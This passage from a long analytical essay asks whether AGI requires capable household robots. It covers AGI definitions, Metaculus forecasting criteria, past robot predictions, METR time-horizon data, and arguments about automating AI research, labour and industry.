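| Marcus, 2022 | Yes, it must cook |
| Morris and colleagues | No, though physical tasks add generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No |

### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary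 scientific discovery, which we don't demand of people. They argued that language models had reached the first two tiers, and that anyone who credits individual humans with general intelligence should credit the models with it too.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, quotes a response to the objection that general intelligence requires a body. The response argues that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. It concludes that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence" and that the objection reflects a bias toward human beings. Johnson reports the related point that an octopus can control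 eight arms independently and humans can't, so general intelligence can't require every ability that some animal has.

The best reply came from a commenter, Daniel Story, because it relies only on Chen and colleagues' own definition. They measure AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, which is already a human-centred standard. If some of those tasks involve moving or handling things, then the alien on the radio may well be intelligent but doesn't have AGI. The octopus example doesn't counter this reply, because the standard never included what an octopus can do with its arms.

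Chen and colleagues could consistently answer that motor control isn't cognitive, as Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues also assume. But then the word "cognitive" already excludes the body from the definition, and the examples of the alien and Hawking only illustrate that exclusion.

Another commenter, Will Conner, argued that a body matters only for the feedback it gets from the environment, and that Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals. He thought the aliens and the brains in vats showed at most that such beings are intelligent, not that they are generally intelligent. These are fair points, but software can also get feedback from environments that aren't physical, as Etzioni pointed out in 1993.

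The Hawking example also only partly supports Chen and colleagues' argument. Hawking couldn't lift a kettle, but he could see one, and he could have told a helper how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to guide the volunteer in London in the same way, and it mistook cocoa for coffee. So the example justifies leaving lifting out of a definition of AGI, but not leaving out the ability to recognise what is on the counter. Later models did better at this, so the gap may not last, but it existed a few months before the comment appeared.

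The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from performance to intelligence. When a person answers well, part of our evidence for intelligence is that a human brain produced the answers. A big enough lookup table could give the same answers without any intelligence. He compares us to a shopper who can no longer trust a quick look at fruit after learning that many people have been making imitations. Household robots raise a similar doubt, because a success counts for less once companies have trained for it. Maudlin goes too far when he says that no performance could ever be enough, because a shopper can still cut the fruit open. But he is right that an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a teenager.

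### How forecasting questions settle the matter

A forecast of AGI needs a definition precise enough to judge whether it came true. Jason Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how he will grade the prediction.

The best-known precise versions are two questions on Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of anyone who cares to make them. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for one system that can do four things:

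1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the difficulty is to work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
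4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot. The stronger question, by Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, does. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, another forecasting site, sets out the conditions:

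1. The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it.
2. With suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car, or something equivalent, by itself.
3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, with at least 75% in every subject.
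4. It gets at least 90% of the interview-level problems right on the first answer in APPS, a set of programming problems that Hendrycks also helped to make.

A single unified system must meet all four conditions. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts.

The community's median dates have moved in both directions:

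| Date of reading | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August to October 2027 | June to October 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between 26 July and 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The first row is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The ranges for October 2025 come from two readings that month. At the latest reading, Metaculus put the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 for the weakly general system, and between 26 March 2028 and October 2036 for the general one. The date for the general system was more than two years earlier than in the June reading.

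### Why the robot doesn't explain the gap

The latest medians are a little over three years apart. Only one of the questions includes a robot, but their other conditions differ too, so the gap doesn't show how long forecasters think robots need to catch up. Barnett's Turing test is much harder than the other question's, because it lasts two hours and the judges are trying to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that even the easier Turing test was the hardest of the four weakly general conditions, because it was the only one with an opponent.

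A system qualifies only when it meets the last of its conditions, so

date of AGI = the latest of the dates on which it meets each condition

If a system could build the car in 2029 but couldn't pass the long Turing test until 2030, removing the car requirement wouldn't change the date when it met all the conditions. An extra condition can also push the median forecast back without being harder than the others. Suppose forecasters give the car and the Turing test each a 70% chance of being achieved by the end of 2030 and treat them as independent. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the median moves past 2030 even though each condition alone is likely to be met by then. Measuring the effect of the robotics requirement would mean asking the same forecasters Barnett's question without the car.

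A forecast from outside Metaculus shows how much the rest of a definition's wording matters. According to Lee, LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026, gives a median date of 2050 for AGI. Its definition covers only non-physical tasks and so requires no robot, yet the date is about 20 years later than the one for Barnett's question. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of those tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The two forecasts also come from different people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, avoid the word AGI for their main milestone and forecast an "Automated Coder", which also has no physical condition.

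On the weakly general question, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February count by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which models had met three of the four conditions, all but the Atari game. That count may be generous, because it credits a different model with each success and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Still, it is odd that models with gold-medal results in mathematics had not yet qualified as "weakly general" by a standard that includes school mathematics. The delay may be partly because developers have little reason to train a model under these rules.

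### Whether four tests can add up to generality

A common criticism of both questions is that a system could pass every test on the list and still not be general. Morris and colleagues argue that passing all five of Marcus's tasks may not show that a system is an AGI, even if failing some of them may show that it isn't. Longterm Wiki summarises a similar warning that a system might meet the Metaculus criteria and still not act independently enough to replace a human worker.

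The car shows how this could happen, because one successful demonstration is enough. A robot that managed the assembly in only 5% of attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The wording does not rule out months of practice on the same kit, and the robot never has to enter an unfamiliar building. Success would be impressive, because current robots are poor at long and precise work, but it would be weaker evidence of situated general intelligence than passing the coffee test.

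Barnett's "unified" condition requires that the system be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it builds the car, and developers can't just combine four specialised programs. This would exclude Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI". It might not exclude a vision-language model that hands the movements over to a trained robot policy, as Astra did with π0.5, since the vision-language model could do all the explaining. Barnett and the two experts may have to decide whether that counts as one system.

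The problem with these lists is that they are short and public, but they don't have to be either. Examiners could instead write down thousands of tasks that people can do and draw 20 at random after the developers have finished the system. A system that can do half of all the tasks would have about a one in a million chance of passing all 20, and one that can do 90% would have about a 12% chance. Passing would then be strong evidence of breadth, even though each task is narrow. The kind of breadth would depend on whether the pool included physical tasks. This calculation doesn't apply to four tests that have been public since 2020, because developers can prepare for each one.

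Hendrycks, whose datasets supply two of Barnett's conditions, seems to have moved in this direction. *A Definition of AGI* specifies abilities instead of a fixed dataset, so that testers can use whatever good tests exist at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more robust, but two honest testers might disagree on the score. Such disagreement would make a forecasting question hard to resolve, so Metaculus has a decent reason to accept tests that are too narrow. Those tests are best treated as a definition of the event people are forecasting, and only as a rough proxy for AGI.

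### The record on household robots

People have been predicting household robots for decades, and most of the dates they gave were too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions from researchers, companies, governments, journalists and analysts, and plotted each predicted arrival date against the year of the prediction. They captioned the plot "Robotics is always about a decade away". A Wall Street analyst quoted in *TIME* in 1983 expected the real market for personal robots to emerge in ten years. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

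*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, repeats several further predictions reported by MIT Technology Review. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year, and Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion of them by 2050. Elon Musk thinks Tesla could sell its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027. Huang's deadline is close, and a 56% success rate at three practised chores is far below human ability.

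The record of past predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates for household robots. It matters to an AGI forecast only if the forecast's definition includes a physical condition, and then only for that condition. If robots take another 20 years, Barnett's question may well resolve late, but a date for LEAP's definition needn't change. The old predictions were also often about something other than what robots could do. The analyst in 1983 was talking about a market, which depends on price, and the Korean minister's prediction is less wrong if a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a robot.

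Forecasters have sometimes been too pessimistic about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Forecasts of when a weakly general AI system would arrive have erred in both directions. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Metaculus forecasters expected one in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had in early 2020. January 2026 passed without one, but the older forecast, for around 2051, now looks far too late.

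A long run of failures can't rule out success soon, either. Someone who has said every year since 1983 that capable household robots were more than ten years away has not yet been proved wrong. But that forecast will be wrong in the last ten years before the robots arrive, and its past success can't show when that period has begun. What robots can do now is better evidence, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues, despite their caption, think it increasingly suggests that capable household robots are coming. For example, MIT Technology Review reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never trained on.

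## Which arguments about near-term AGI need a capable robot

People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years tend to rely on one or more of three arguments. In the research argument, AI takes over AI research and so speeds up its own progress. In the labour argument, it replaces nearly all human workers. In the industry argument, it runs mines, power stations and factories without people. A robot's failure to clean a kitchen counts against some premises of these arguments but is irrelevant to others.

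| Argument | Premise | Needs abstract general intelligence? | Needs situated physical competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI can do nearly all of an AI researcher's work | Not necessarily | No |
| | Progress then speeds up, even with the chips already available | No | No |
| | The resulting systems are good at nearly everything | Yes | Only if "everything" includes physical work |
| Labour | AI can do nearly all non-physical jobs | Yes, or a huge set of specialists | No |
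| | Robots can do nearly all physical jobs | To some extent | Yes, in many kinds of workplace |
| | There are enough affordable robots | No | No, but it needs factories and parts |
| Industry | AI can plan and manage production | Largely | No |
| | Machines can do every essential physical step, including repairs | To some extent | Yes, but in industry and not in homes |
| | Machines can replace themselves before they wear out | No | Yes |

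### Automating AI research

The research argument doesn't require general intelligence in the abstract sense at the start, because a system that was very good at AI research and hopeless at law could still speed up AI research. The system would need broad competence in one kind of environment, but that environment consists of code, data and running experiments, much like the operating systems that Etzioni recommended to Brooks.

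The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, around September 2027.

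These figures come mostly from software tasks and don't predict performance on housework. On METR's measure, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the same time, directed the coffee-making in London, its horizon was probably no more than eight minutes, about a seventeenth of GPT-5's.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

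A bigger problem is that real research is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew at the pace METR measured, they would be only 18 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

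METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth studying, so poor judgement threatens the research argument far more than poor physical skill does.

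The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can advance a long way without much of that judgement. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics, where AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

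Patel reasons that models are best at problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has more of these than one might think. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change in the training recipe produces a better model, and they can find out by trying it. Working through thousands of plausible ideas is therefore more useful to them than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers already had its main components, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

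This argument is good for improvements that a small experiment can reveal. It is weaker for ideas that work only in very large models, because each test requires an expensive training run.

There is also evidence that research has already sped up. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. But nobody credits robots with any of the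 speed-up, so research can apparently accelerate to some degree without them.

AI progress may not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed counts against the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents faster progress, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

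In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI could make ten years of progress in about six months by using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data more efficiently. A robot's performance in a kitchen gives neither of them much reason to change his estimate.

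To produce an AGI, the gains also have to spread beyond AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check. So the last premise of the research argument requires abstract general intelligence, but it requires a robot only if "the best experts in every field" include surgeons and cooks.

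### Whether research needs hands

AI could take over AI research without robots, because people could keep building data centres, replacing faulty parts and making chips. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed of progress. Under this definition, chip factories could still employ all their workers.

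Physical work can still hold research back by being slow. The hardware developer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, points out that a chip takes three months to make and that parts from China take three weeks by ship, however clever the customer is. If physical work and waiting take up a share w of a project, and AI does everything else s times as fast, then

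speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast. An AI research project that is 5% physical work would then go 6.9 times as fast. A biology project that is 50% physical work would go only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would at most double its speed. These shares are invented, and better researchers might need fewer experiments, which would reduce the physical share. But the need for physical work clearly limits biology or materials science much more than it limits AI research. Even in a biology laboratory, a person can do the physical work, since a model could direct a technician much as Claude directed the Londoner.

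### Replacing nearly all labour

The labour argument needs robots. Anthropic's estimates imply that physical tasks take up about 45% of American working hours, so software alone could replace only a little over half of the work.

Software hasn't yet replaced the non-physical half either. Even Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. METR notes that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every job. The people it pays to do the tasks start each one with little context, like new hires, so a professional who knows the work may be much faster. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

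A robot that cleaned kitchens reliably would support the premise about physical jobs, though only for one kind of workplace. A roof or a hospital ward calls for other skills. Somebody also has to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how fast that could happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand:

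| | Humanoid robots per year |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | About 16,000 |
| Most that the current supply of gearboxes allows | About 500,000 |
| Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Plausible by the end of 2030 | 5 to 10 million |
| Possible by then if things go unusually well | Over 15 million |

One limit on robot production is the time it takes to build factories, which is six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. Another is the supply of precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Cameras and batteries aren't a limit, because the world already makes far more of them than robots would use.

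Billions of people do physical work. Suppose robots replace one billion of them, and each robot, working around the clock, does the work of three people. That would take about 333 million robots. Building them would take 33 years at a steady 10 million a year, or about five years if output started at 10 million and doubled annually. American production of fighter planes nearly tripled each year during the Second World War, so annual doubling is possible for a while, but wartime governments could order car factories to make weapons. The labour argument therefore depends heavily on how long fast growth in production can last, which has little to do with either sense of general intelligence.

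Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Someone can therefore expect household robots very soon and still think that machines are a long way from doing all human work.

Erdil's main reason in the November debate is doubt about the intelligence explosion. He and Tamay Besiroglu gave a broader reason in an older interview, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They argued that the Industrial Revolution took more than horsepower, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and that very smart AI would likewise be only one of many changes involved. Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

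### Running an industry without people

The industry argument covers fewer tasks than the labour argument. Machines that only have to keep an industry going don't need to cut hair, look after the old or make coffee, so they could mostly do without the skills that the household test measures. They could also work in places built for them, using fixed arms, cranes and driverless trucks.

Unlike the labour argument, the industry argument requires machines to do every job that an industry needs. If robots replaced 99% of workers, the labour argument would be almost completely right, but industry would still stop if the missing 1% were the people who repair the power stations. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines in a sector can just barely produce something without any people. No major sector has reached it. In farming, for example, combine harvesters would sit idle if nobody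 could do any farm work.

The machines must also replace themselves. A simple condition for this is that

hours a robot works in its life / robot hours needed to make a new one

is greater than 1, where the hours needed include the robot's share of the work in mines, chip factories and power stations. Suppose a robot works 6,000 hours a year for five years, or 30,000 hours. If a new robot takes 10,000 hours, each can produce three more. If it takes 40,000 hours, the robots will gradually die out once the people have gone.

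Final assembly would be a very small part of the labour needed to build humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run factories that make 10 million humanoids a year. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is 8 to 24 hours per robot. Most of the labour goes into producing the gearboxes, chips, metal and electricity further up the supply chain. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have put many capable robots to work.

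Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become but very little about how long it would then take to build particular technologies. It identifies only one public attempt that starts from explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. If that is right, energy need not hold such an economy back for long. But the calculation assumes that the robot labour is available, which the industry argument has to establish.

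### A household robot as a sign that AGI is near

A robot making a bed in an unfamiliar house is evidence of near-term AGI, in the abstract sense of general intelligence, only if a robot without that intelligence, or something close to it, would probably have failed. That is hard to maintain after Figure's trial, in which a robot that had practised only three chores made the bed two times out of three.

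The inference would be much stronger if the skill had come from training on something other than housework. Suppose a general-purpose model with no training on robots or housework made coffee in 45 of 50 unfamiliar homes. It would have had to work out most of the job from what it had learned elsewhere, which is what abstract general intelligence should make possible. Astra is the closest example so far, but it still pours badly, and OpenAI may have trained it on robot data.

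The believer could also be right because of how AGI is defined. If AGI must be able to do physical tasks, and AI can already do nearly everything else, then a capable household robot removes one of the last obstacles. In that case AGI is near even if the robot learned all its skills by practicing in kitchens, as long as the definition counts a loose combination, such as a language model that calls a separate robot policy, as one system.

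### A dirty kitchen as a sign that AGI is far off

At the end of 2026, no robot can reliably clean whatever kitchen it enters. A sceptic who concludes from this that AGI is far off must also assume that AGI requires such a robot and that such a robot is far off.

The labour argument requires a robot that can do housework, since cleaning kitchens is a common job. The industry argument requires one only in the sense that a machine too clumsy for a kitchen may also be too clumsy to repair a pump. The research argument doesn't require one, because an AI could transform AI research from inside a data centre even if no robot could do housework.

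The other premise needs evidence about the pace of progress, which today's failures don't provide. Astra would have surprised anyone who had judged general-purpose models by GPT-5.5's attempts to steer a robot. The sceptic has a stronger case about the number of robots, because factories and gearboxes set limits that a better model can't quickly remove.

A stronger sceptical argument is that the robot's failures in the kitchen are signs of a more general weakness. Astra sometimes left the refrigerator open because it lost track of what it had changed, and Patel complains that models doing office work are poor at learning. If the same weakness causes both problems, it would also spoil research projects that last for months, so failures in the kitchen would be relevant to the argument about research. One could test this by checking whether the models that lose track of a room also lose track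 of a long programming project. For now, METR's results count against the idea, because models often finish software tasks that take an expert more than a full day.

### Whether AI researchers would soon solve robotics

The best reason to connect the two senses of general intelligence is that teaching a robot to move is a kind of AI research, since it involves designing models, training methods and simulators. If AI became as good at this as the best people, and much faster, robots might learn to clean kitchens soon afterwards. Much of what the labour and industry arguments depend on would then follow from the research argument. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects limitations such as models' need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

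Astra's progress with robot arms gives this some support. Better software can also make up for poor hardware. Denain and Rivière give the example of Physical Intelligence, whose robots do precise work with simple grippers.

The usual reply is that data, hardware and production take time. Data may be the least serious problem, because many people and robots can collect it at once, as the people who film themselves for Figure already do. Much of the testing can go quickly too. To be 95% sure that a robot succeeds at at least 99% of its chores, a company needs about 300 consecutive successes (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), which a hundred robots could complete in an afternoon.

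Rare accidents are much harder to rule out. To be equally sure that a robot seriously hurts someone less than once in a million hours, the company needs about three million hours without such an accident. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days, and ten robots would take 41 years. A good simulator could shorten the testing, but first somebody would have to show that it models toddlers and wet floors accurately.

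Hardware could add further delays. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. Denain and Rivière estimate that if enough of the industry copied such hands, the number of gearboxes per robot could triple or more. The added gearboxes would have to be much smaller than those in other joints, and existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make them.

How long this takes depends on what counts as solving robotics. Suppose human researchers would need another five years to build a reliable kitchen robot, and physical trials and waiting for parts make up a fifth of that time. By the formula for research projects, infinitely fast thinking would cut the total to one year. If half of the time is physical, it would cut the total to two and a half years. So the reply gives good reason to expect a delay of months or years, but not decades, before the first such robot.

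Replacing a billion workers would take longer, because companies would still have to make hundreds of millions of robots. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion of production, and AI might run it faster. But AI would still have to start with existing factories, and the first new ones would take months to build.

If AI systems that do research solve robotics, reliable household robots will arrive after the AI that designed them. Anyone who waits for a robot that can clean a kitchen before taking the research argument seriously would then be waiting for a result of the very research the argument predicts.
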